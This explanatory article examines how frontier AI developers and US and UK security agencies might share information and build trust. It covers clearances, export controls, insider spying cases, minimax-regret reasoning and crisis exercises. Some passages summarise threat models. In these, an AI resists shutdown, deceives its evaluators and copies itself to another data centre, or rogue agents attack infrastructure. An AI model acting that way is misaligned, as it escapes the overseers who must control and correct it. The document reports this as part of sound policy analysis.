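# Communication and trust between AI developers and national security agencies

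## Who are the two communities, and what does each know that the other does not?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, with DeepSeek and other Chinese firms not far behind. Their models are dual-use, which means they serve civilian purposes as well as harmful or military ones. A model that can find flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and attackers who want to break in. Security agencies, meaning a state's defence, intelligence, homeland security and nuclear weapons bodies, employ the people who study such attackers. Much of what the companies know is protected as trade secrets, and much of what the agencies know is classified.

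Some analysts and officials argue that the two communities should build communication channels and trust now, however fast AI progresses. Others distrust the secrecy this would bring, or how agencies would use early access. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, with some from the United Kingdom, and the relevant agencies are in those two countries.

| Body | Country | What it does |
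|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | US | Coordinates the US intelligence agencies |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US | Intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | US | Recruits human sources abroad and analyses foreign intelligence |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | US | Investigates federal crimes and catches foreign spies inside the country |
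| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | US | Prepares for emergencies; its cyber agency, CISA, helps companies defend critical infrastructure |
| Department of Defense | US | Runs the armed forces and buys AI for them |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | US | Maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, within the Department of Energy |
| GCHQ | UK | Intercepts foreign communications; its National Cyber Security Centre advises companies on defence |
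| MI5 | UK | Counters spies and terrorists at home and advises firms on insider threats |
| MI6 | UK | Recruits human sources abroad |
| Ministry of Defence | UK | Runs the armed forces and the nuclear weapons programme |

Two civilian bodies act as intermediaries between these agencies and the companies: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Under agreements with developers, their staff test models before public release. On the industry side, the Frontier Model Forum lets leading developers share safety and threat information with one another. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed the Forum as a point of contact for the agencies. It has also pointed to a more ambitious idea from a bipartisan Senate group, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC)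 for AI. Companies in a single sector use an ISAC to share information about who is attacking or misusing systems, and how.

Until recently, few people had worked on both sides. In the Aspen Security Forum panel *Cracking the Code* (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI recalled that when she joined the company about a year and a half earlier, perhaps one colleague had any national security background. More people with that background now hold senior positions. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a former NSA director on OpenAI's board, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years as its head of corporate security, and a former CIA deputy director on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Many of the newer recruits were hired to protect the company from spies, which is a narrower job than telling the government what the company has built. Mulligan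 said in 2025 that such conversations with the government happened because people like her decided to start them, and that they were not yet routine.

### Who owns the work

The US government owned the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it, paid for it and decided who could know what. Private firms such as DuPont built and operated plants under government contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept fissile material under government ownership and treated weapon-design information as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Most of the people involved were vetted before they learned secret information.

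Frontier AI developed in the opposite order. Companies raised private money, hired researchers worldwide and reached capabilities of military interest before any agency had a say in who worked there. Mulligan told the Aspen audience that no technology of this consequence had come exclusively from the private sector before, and she named electricity among the earlier cases in which government had a role. Her history is doubtful, since private inventors and companies built the first American electric grids. Her description of the present is sounder, and CSET's researchers likewise describe critical information about frontier capabilities as siloed in private companies. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy drive that President Trump ordered in late 2025, has drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project, as New Kerala reported, but the leading models still belong to companies. An official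 who wants to know what those models can do has to ask the companies, buy access, or find a legal power to compel an answer.

### What developers see

A developer's staff work with a model for weeks or months before its release, and with some models that the company never releases. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, treats these internal models as the most valuable target for a thief, because they are more advanced than anything on sale and may speed up AI research. The article warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about them than American security officials do. It gives no example of this happening, but the claim is plausible because a hacker inside the company's network can see the model, while officials depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

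The company learns about its model's capabilities first. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in spring 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held emergency briefings with bank executives about the cybersecurity risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had built and measured.

Developers also see what their customers do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of an Iran-linked user who had used its Claude model for military reconnaissance. *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the user compiled "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces from ship and aircraft transponders, satellite-imagery queries and public military photographs. The Indian Express' *How Iran-linked users put Claude AI to work tracking US Navy warships* adds that the user collected the names of American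 personnel from photo captions and researched weaknesses in satellite terminals aboard ships. All the source material was public, and a naval intelligence officer could have found the same photographs, but Anthropic was in a position to watch one customer assemble them into a handbook. The company banned the account and passed its findings to government agencies. The link to Iran rests on Anthropic's own investigation.

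### What agencies see

Weapons knowledge is the clearest example of what companies lack. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerous, an examiner has to know the correct answer, which is a state secret. The NNSA therefore evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, an arrangement that CSET cites as a working partnership. CSET also wants CAISI and the national laboratories to continue using classified datasets to evaluate chemical and biological risks.

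When a model is stolen through distillation, the company and the government may each know only part of what happened. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the copy picks up the original's abilities at much lower cost. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that the government had information about "industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China to distil American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Anthropic had already traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and named three Chinese developers as responsible, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. A company can count suspicious accounts on its own service, but it has a much harder time learning who gave the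 orders or whether the same people are targeting its competitors. An intelligence agency may be able to find out both. Some of the government's information may have come from the companies.

A criminal case at OpenAI that has not yet gone to trial involved both kinds of knowledge. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company's cameras had filmed an engineer, a Saudi citizen, near the room on several dates. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, OpenAI called the FBI, dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights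 (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

Government lawyers then added facts that a private employer could hardly have gathered. In The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors describe messages from a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit the engineer for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and plane tickets for his wife and child paid for by a Saudi military official. The prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, although agencies are supposed to specialise in adversaries' intentions. The complaint charges him with intercepting conversations and does not allege spying. Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reports that he has since left custody on bond and that his lawyer has said he looks forward to defending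 the case.

### Why secrets travel badly into an AI company

Officials classify information when its disclosure could damage national security. The United States has three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), ranked by how serious the damage could be; the United Kingdom uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level, granted only after vetting that covers matters such as finances and foreign contacts. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds a document must also judge that a cleared person needs it for a particular task before sharing it, so two people with Top Secret clearances in neighbouring offices may know nothing of each other's work.

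The usual way round this is a tear line, which marks the point in a classified report below which a less sensitive version can go to a wider audience. Suppose an agency learns from an intercepted call that a foreign service plans to place an applicant in an AI laboratory. The text above the line describes the call and names the service. A recruiter without clearance sees only the text below it, which advises a second look at applicants with a certain kind of employment history. The recruiter can act on that advice but cannot judge how good the evidence is. When even the lower version would expose a source or a method, CSET suggests that agencies share their security practices instead, since they have long experience of running secure facilities.

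These rules work reasonably well at a defence contractor, where the people on a secret project must hold clearances as a condition of the job. AI companies hired without that condition. US agencies grant full clearances only to citizens, with narrow exceptions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure overstates the obstacle because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Still, The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that the first 11 researchers Meta announced for its Superintelligence Lab were all immigrants, seven of them born in China. A cleared security chief who learns of a weakness in the company's training systems may have to ask uncleared engineers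 to rebuild them without telling them why.

Export law adds a second barrier. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had offered companies government help with vetting their staff. Just Security explains that this help would be useful partly because California law can require an employer that commissions an outside background investigation to tell the candidate its scope and provide a copy of the report on request.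 Those disclosures are a problem when the investigation concerns a foreign intelligence service.

The insider threat is real. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. But nationality is an imprecise way to screen for it. The OpenAI engineer was a permanent resident, whom export law does not count as a foreign person, and one of the former Twitter employees whom prosecutors accused of spying for Saudi Arabia was a US citizen. The Just Security article recommends matching the vetting to the level of access, with light checks for most staff and rigorous ones for the few who could move model weights. It also warns that broad exclusion would send researchers to competitors abroad. Research by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) partly supports this concern. It found that the United States keeps most of the top Chinese-origin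 AI researchers it already has, but limited data showed signs that fewer are choosing to come.

### Trust, verification and compulsion

Some of the anxiety about Chinese staff stems from Chinese law and has little to do with their loyalties. In 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and several colleagues objected to the presence of Chinese nationals at US national laboratories, citing the duties that China's security laws place on all its citizens. The law usually cited is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Its Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies request that help, and Article 28 provides for up to 15 days' detention for obstructing them.

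Foreign governments can be sure that the law grants this power on paper, but they have to guess how Chinese officials apply it to AI companies. There is no well-documented public case of an intelligence officer invoking the law against an AI developer. Article 7 imposes a duty of secrecy, so the lack of public cases proves little either way. Chinese officials deny that the law requires companies to spy abroad, and lawyers disagree over whether Article 7 creates a duty of its own or merely states a principle.

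Compulsion of this kind secures cooperation without trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, regardless of whether one can monitor or control that party. A developer that tells an agency about a dangerous capability before release is trusting it in this sense, because the agency could leak the information, exploit the capability or restrict the product. Verification reduces the need for trust, because an agency whose experts have tested a model need not rely on the developer's description of it. The law can also make trust less risky through a safe harbour, which is a legal promise that nobody will use information shared in good faith to punish the person who shared it. Democratic governments also use compulsion, as Anthropic found in June 2026.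 An agency that has such powers and wants companies to be candid must persuade them that it will not respond to a disclosure with an order.

### Planning without agreed odds

How much this matters depends on how capable AI becomes and how soon. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, written by four RAND researchers and published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, treats the arrival of human-level AI as plausible and its pace as unknown. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the possible futures. It differs from ordinary risk, such as roulette, where everyone accepts the odds.

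Published forecasts of advanced AI are decades apart. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems matching or exceeding Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. Part of the gap arises because the two forecasts describe somewhat different milestones. But when the survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same as machines doing every task better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

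Someone deciding under these conditions cannot simply pick the policy with the best expected result, because that result depends on odds that nobody agrees on. They can instead look for a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none. They can also compare choices by their regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that future would have.

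## Why build the relationship before knowing how fast AI will advance?

People who want AI developers and security agencies to build channels now usually rest their case on three premises:

- A working channel takes a long time to build, because the people on each side need clearances, legal agreements and some experience of one another before they will share anything sensitive.
- A channel costs little compared with the damage that a badly handled crisis could do.
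- A channel is useful whether AI advances slowly, at a medium pace or fast.

If all of this is true, nobody has to settle the dispute over forecasts first. An official who waits for clear evidence of fast progress will start building the channel only when the government already needs it. The argument fails if any of the premises is false, or if closeness between companies and agencies does serious harm of its own, as many critics believe.

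The relationship would be useful even if AI advanced slowly, though this is perhaps the easiest part of the argument to doubt. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota for a Canadian policy institute, argues that the world would still change a great deal if AI capabilities froze at their 2026 level, because economies take years to absorb existing systems, as they did with electricity. Spies and criminals would keep adopting these systems too. The Iran-linked user who compiled targeting handbooks and the companies that distilled Claude all used models that were already on sale.

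### Who makes the argument

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* in February 2025. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd wrote it, and two colleagues joined them when Harvard's Berkman Klein Center hosted a discussion of it that May. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 sets out the five problems:

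- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back.
- It might shift the balance of power more gradually, to the benefit of whichever states adopt it best. They need not be the ones that invent it.
- It might guide non-experts through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own and resist attempts to turn it off.
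- The race to build it might cause a war, especially if states misjudge how close their rivals are.

Developers are better placed to spot some of these dangers, and intelligence agencies to spot others, such as a rival government misjudging the race. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best human programmers. In his spoken remarks, he said part of the difficulty was that the government was not developing the technology. He wanted officials to understand it, try out uses for it and plan for contingencies. He did not ask for a standing channel to the companies, although all three tasks would be hard without one.

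*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists six policy options, including a structured and trusted way for frontier developers to share information with government, such as reports of incidents. The list followed a meeting at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, where the federation and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, brought together about 80 people from government, national security institutions, universities, companies and civil society. Some expected AGI within the decade and others in ten to twenty years, while a few positions in the debate were that the idea was too incoherent or too distant to deserve officials' sustained attention. There was much more agreement on "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps that would be useful even without a confident forecast. The federation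 drew up the six options itself after the meeting, and no individual participant endorsed them.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, make a similar argument from history. American leaders could see many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd conclude that national security leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI. Mitre and Predd, introducing RAND's research programme in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, wrote of preparing for AGI "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives".

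Other people want to go much further than a channel. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Many at the Capitol meeting doubted that a "Manhattan Project for AI" was the right model. The options are to wait, build a standing channel or integrate fully with the state. In a standing channel, named people on both sides hold clearances, meet regularly and have agreed rules for what they share, while each side makes its own decisions. Under full integration, the state directs the work and brings the developer inside its secrecy system.

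### Choosing without odds

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at RAND, described a way to make such choices in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It became known as robust decision making. Analysts list the available policies, the things nobody can predict, and their measures of success. They build a computer model that connects these and run each policy through a very large number of possible futures. They then look for the conditions under which a promising policy does badly and revise it, often by adding a signpost, an event that would trigger a change of course. After several rounds they have a policy that does acceptably in most futures and a description of the futures in which it would fail. Water planners in the Colorado River basin have used the method. The AI reports described above use some of its terms but include no such modeling.

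In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a simpler rule for the same kind of problem, called minimax regret. An option's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any option would produce in that future. A decision-maker using the rule chooses the option whose largest regret across all the futures is lowest, without having to assign probabilities to them.

The following example is illustrative. The losses are invented, in arbitrary units of harm, and the figures in brackets are regrets.

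| Choice | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 30 (20) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Standing channel | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |
| Full integration | 40 (40) | 25 (15) | 20 (0) | 40 |

Waiting is best if progress is slow, since nobody has spent anything. If progress is fast, waiting leads to a loss of 100, which is 80 more than under full integration. Integration is the best preparation for fast progress, but if progress is slow, the country has put its leading industry under state direction for no benefit. The channel is best only in the middle case, but it is the preferred choice overall because its largest regret is 20, less than that of either alternative. It still leaves some regret under slow and fast progress, so "low-regret" is a more accurate description than "no regrets".

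If medium progress is impossible, then with these losses the channel does best on average when the chance of fast progress is between about 8% and 64%. Waiting does better below that range, and full integration does better above it. A person could therefore be quite sceptical about fast AI progress and still prefer the channel to waiting.

All of this depends on the numbers, and an author can easily choose ones that make a moderate option win. The most important number is the small cost assigned to the channel under slow progress. It is meant to cover salaries, secure rooms, lawyers and the time of the few people who understand both AI and security, but it leaves out any damage the relationship itself might do.

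### Adding a harm to closeness

Suppose that getting close to the state does some further harm, *h*, in every future, and that this harm is the same for the channel and full integration, while waiting avoids it. Under slow progress, the channel now has a loss of 5 + *h* and waiting has none, so the channel's regret is 5 + *h*. Under fast progress, integration is still the best option, with a loss of 20 + *h*, so the regret of waiting falls from 80 to 80 − *h*. The two regrets are equal when 5 + *h* = 80 − *h*, which gives *h* = 37.5. If *h* is higher than that, waiting has the lowest maximum regret.

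In this example, an objector has to believe that the channel does harm in every future, and that this harm is more than seven times the channel's ordinary burden, though still well below the 100 lost when progress is fast and everyone is unprepared. If the harm arises only under slow progress, it must exceed 75 for waiting to be the better choice. If it arises only under fast progress, waiting ties with the channel at 60 and is better only above 80. A harm that would also occur under waiting makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every option and leaves the regrets unchanged.

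The threshold of 37.5 should not be taken too seriously, even as an illustration. Minimax regret has a well-known defect in that its result can depend on options nobody would choose. Removing full integration from the list makes the channel the best available option under fast progress, which reduces the regret from waiting and lowers the threshold to 27.5. With a harm of 30, the method therefore selects the channel if integration is on the list and waiting if it is not. An advocate who mentions a drastic option only to make a moderate one look sensible may be exploiting this defect, knowingly or not.

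### Capture and racing

In his farewell address in 1961, President Eisenhower warned that the military and its suppliers could gain unwarranted influence over the government. He also warned that policy could become captive to a scientific and technological elite, and that government money could come to dominate research. AI companies could likewise gain too much influence over the government, or the government over them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might bend regulation to its own interests. The experts most often mentioned setting the agenda, lobbying, influencing academics and controlling information. A private channel to officials could help companies with at least two of these, setting the agenda and controlling information. An agency with inside knowledge of a company also has more ways to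 put pressure on it, and the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 shows that such pressure can be severe.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) gives some idea of what capture might look like in a crisis. In the exercises, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as a cabinet. Criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. To act against the company, ministers would have had to admit their own failure and turn on a national asset. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks independently, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

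These results partly support the objection. The government in the scenario was the company's patron, a relationship closer to full integration than to a channel. A government that keeps its distance but cannot test the model also depends on the developer's account, so waiting does not avoid this part of the harm. The officials proposed independent technical capacity and structured information flows, with public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more information. Dealing with several developers would also help, since each could contradict the others. These measures would still leave the slower kind of capture, in which officials come to see the world as the companies do, perhaps because they hope to work for them later. That would do damage even if AI stalled, so of the objections, capture comes closest to a harm that would occur however fast AI advances.

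The fear of a faster arms race has some formal support. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI teams that can each skimp on safety to finish sooner. The danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk. Intelligence about Chinese laboratories is one of the main things agencies could offer American developers, and on this model it might make everybody less safe. Mitre himself accepts the general worry, and in a June 2025 talk he stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse.

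Some evidence for building the relationship early comes from a RAND exercise about an imagined Chinese crash programme. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players drew opposite conclusions from the same information, depending on what they already believed about the race.

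Those who favour channels reply that accurate information often calms a race. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in the early 1960s showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The players in the Two Moonshots exercise likewise wanted a way to check the claims they were given. At the Capitol meeting, panellists pointed out that China was putting more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on reaching a breakthrough first, and an agency that told developers this might slow them down. The effect depends on what the agency says and whether its estimates are sound. In the example, a harm that would occur mostly if AI advances fast has to be very large to justify waiting, as an avoidable war between nuclear powers would be.

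### Secrecy and lock-in

Critics of early ties between AI developers and national security agencies fear that these ties would bring government secrecy to AI research before anyone knows which facts are dangerous. In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described such secrecy as a form of regulation that the public cannot see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is usually wary of regulation, argued in a 2024 *TIME* article that frontier developers should tell the public about their models' important capabilities, the goals they train into the models, and their safety arguments. A company with a private channel to an agency might consider its duty done once it had told the agency. Outside scientists could not then check the company's reasoning, and its own safety researchers without security clearances might not be free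 to discuss the problem.

The usual reply is that a channel should carry only what cannot safely be public, such as the working details of an attack, and that the tear line is meant to separate those details from the rest. That is sound in principle, but officials tend to classify more than they need to when they can be penalized for disclosing too much but not for disclosing too little. The reply would be more convincing if companies had to publish a summary of each serious finding on a fixed date, unless an official gave written reasons for delay. The harm could also be measured over time. The critics would have a strong case if developers with close ties to agencies started to publish less about their models than other developers.

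The worry about lock-in is that a developer or an agency will commit early to a partner that turns out badly. The best argument for waiting comes from *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), in which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed that it can be worth postponing a project that looks profitable today when the decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way. A new government can later change an agency's aims, and a developer can change owners. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point to work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) on how a small group, in a company or a government, could use advanced AI to seize power. A relationship that gave one agency exclusive access to one company's best model might help such a group.

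Two fears go under this name. The first is that a modest channel will slide into full integration. The example suggests that this alone is not a reason to wait, because even if the slide were certain, the largest regret would be 40, the figure for integration, against 80 for waiting. The second is that the partner will abuse whatever closeness it gets, and this could exceed the threshold. Waiting gives limited protection against such abuse, because in a crisis a company must deal with whoever runs the agencies at the time, and it will have fewer agreed limits to invoke. Terms that make the channel easy to close would protect it more. For example, agreements could expire unless both sides renewed them, and exclusive arrangements could be prohibited for both agencies and companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend checks inside companies, inside states and between states, so that no single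 faction controls the most powerful systems.

A legal safe harbour would reduce some of these harms. None of the four objections defeats the case for a channel, but all matter for its design, and all are stronger against full integration than against a channel.

### How long the groundwork takes

The case for building the relationship early depends partly on how long it takes to set up a channel. Clearances, which must be in place before anyone shares classified information, are the easiest part to measure. In late 2024, the agency that runs most American background investigations took about eight months on average to process new Top Secret cases, excluding the slowest tenth. A company also needs a clearance for its premises before it can store classified material. A government body or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for that clearance and show that it needs the access.

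Governments can shorten the vetting process when they want to. They grant interim clearances, and they sometimes brief executives on a single threat without full vetting. A determined administration could probably put a few people from each leading developer in a secure room within days, but it could not so quickly produce engineers and officials who know what the other side's warnings mean. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says a common finding of the organisation's AI research is that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it arrives. That is a reasonable judgement, but no one has measured how long it takes engineers and officials to learn to interpret each other's warnings.

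*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. It describes three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals model weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, it considers how officials would find out, what they could do, and where the gaps were.

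Their loss-of-control story shows why a channel might matter. A company's models have been speeding up its AI research two- or threefold, and a new model raises this to about tenfold. Tests suggest the new model may soon be able to deceive its evaluators and copy itself to another data centre. The company fears a less careful competitor will overtake it, so it starts using the model. Some employees are worried about national security, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Some officials have heard of the danger, but they rank it below China and misuse.

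Wasil and colleagues noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They recommended regular interviews with staff at frontier developers, a hotline answered by people who understand AI emergencies, auditors stationed inside the companies, and drills to test the plans. Their study analyzes hypothetical scenarios based on assumptions that they defend as plausible but do not claim are certain. It therefore shows that a gap existed in 2024, but not how likely that gap is to cause problems.

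### What happened in the exercises

In 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the US cyber agency CISA plans with private companies, held two AI tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies attended the first, in Virginia in June, and worked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. The second, in San Francisco in September, dealt with an AI incident in financial services. CISA used both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what companies can voluntarily report about attacks on AI systems and what the agency will do with the reports. The rehearsed incidents were fairly ordinary compared with the scenarios that worry RAND.

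RAND has run a much larger series called Infinite Potential. According to Girven, a RAND researcher, it held 52 sessions across nine crisis scenarios in about a year, with participants playing for more than 1,400 hours combined. Most groups have ten to sixteen people, and a session lasts two hours. The players usually act as the president's senior national security advisers. They receive a briefing, argue about what to recommend, and then learn that the situation has changed, generally for the worse.

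In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, players read intelligence that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, then heard that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted government support. The right response depended on whether these technical claims were true. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be better able to judge such claims. The players also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies, one that could grow into collaboration as the technology became more powerful. Some considered giving the companies access to classified data.

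*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game that began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. Until then, the groups could not agree on a response because they did not know whom to blame. An attack by China would call for military preparations near Taiwan, while a runaway AI would call for urgent cooperation with China. Players wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, and many thought this would require partnerships with AI companies, which have most of the expertise.

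They also looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They listed three: stronger cyber defences, the isolation of compromised data centres, and plans to disable dangerous machines. The players also supported partnership with developers, but listed it separately, as one possible way to get the analysis done. The other was for the government to build its own team.

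RAND's biological exercise gave the channel even less prominence. In ten sessions, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 players dealt with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus and a race by states and other groups to acquire similar weapons. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government with limited money and attention might reasonably fund disease monitoring first, since it also helps against natural outbreaks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. A channel to developers competes with other robust options, which the three-row table above omits.

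The European exercises involved 15 to 20 senior officials in each country. Halfway through, a rival to FlowGPT appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards, and its developer had released the weights for anyone to download. Until then the government could at least pressure one company, but now no company's cooperation would solve the problem. This limits every argument for channels to leading developers. The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted thresholds for that decision to be agreed in advance.

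The workshop behind Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report brought together about 30 security officials, researchers and people from the AI industry in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Participants considered five paths for AI up to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth, and combined them with different assumptions about how controllable AI would be and how many developers would lead. The resulting futures included a world much like today's, a contest between superintelligent systems, a single dominant power and an AI that no one controls. The main conclusion was that governments should prepare for the full range. The recommended measures varied a good deal, from faster adoption and better cyber defence if AI stalls to international cooperation to prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable AI. A channel to developers could inform either policy but would not help a government choose between them.

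These sessions provide limited evidence, because the organisers choose the crisis and tend to be people who already take advanced AI seriously. Donors concerned about AI risk, including Open Philanthropy, help fund RAND's work on AGI, although RAND says they have no influence on its findings. The Robot Insurgency report counts 50 participant places across its four runs. Current or former officials filled 17 of them, 11 in a single run, and analysts filled the rest. The report mentions nobody from an AI company, so only the government side of the proposed partnership was present to call for it.

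Players' wish for a channel during a crisis does not show that one would have helped. A better test would give some groups a working channel and others none, then compare their decisions. Smith and colleagues have proposed something close to this, with future sessions in which players can already trace an attack. Even this test would not measure the downsides of a channel in years without an emergency, because every scenario contains one. Capture, growing secrecy and changes in a partner's character develop over such years, so they could not appear in a two-hour game.

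## What makes it rational for a developer and an agency to trust each other?

A standing channel is useful only if both sides will risk sharing sensitive information through it. Psychologists, game theorists and economists have studied when such risks make sense. They worked mostly with offices, student volunteers and simple mathematical models, so their results apply to AI companies and intelligence agencies only by analogy.

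### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) argues that one party's trust in another depends on how it judges the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust also depends on how willing the first party is to trust people in general, which matters most before it knows anything about the other side.

Ability means competence in a particular field, and it does not carry over to others. An agency may be excellent at tracing hackers and poor at interpreting a test of an AI model. It may also be bad at keeping secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. A developer has reason to ask whether an agency could keep a description of its model's weaknesses secret. The agency has similar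 doubts about the developer, since a company that finds a recording device in its executive conference room may not be able to protect a classified warning.

Benevolence is the belief that the other party wishes you well, apart from anything it stands to gain. The standard example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without any reward. Neither a developer nor an agency can promise much benevolence, because officials owe their loyalty to the state and company directors owe theirs to the company. They do share some interests, such as keeping a foreign service from stealing a model's weights, and they can work together to prevent that without much goodwill. Mayer and colleagues would call this cooperation without trust, because neither side is exposed to much harm from the other.

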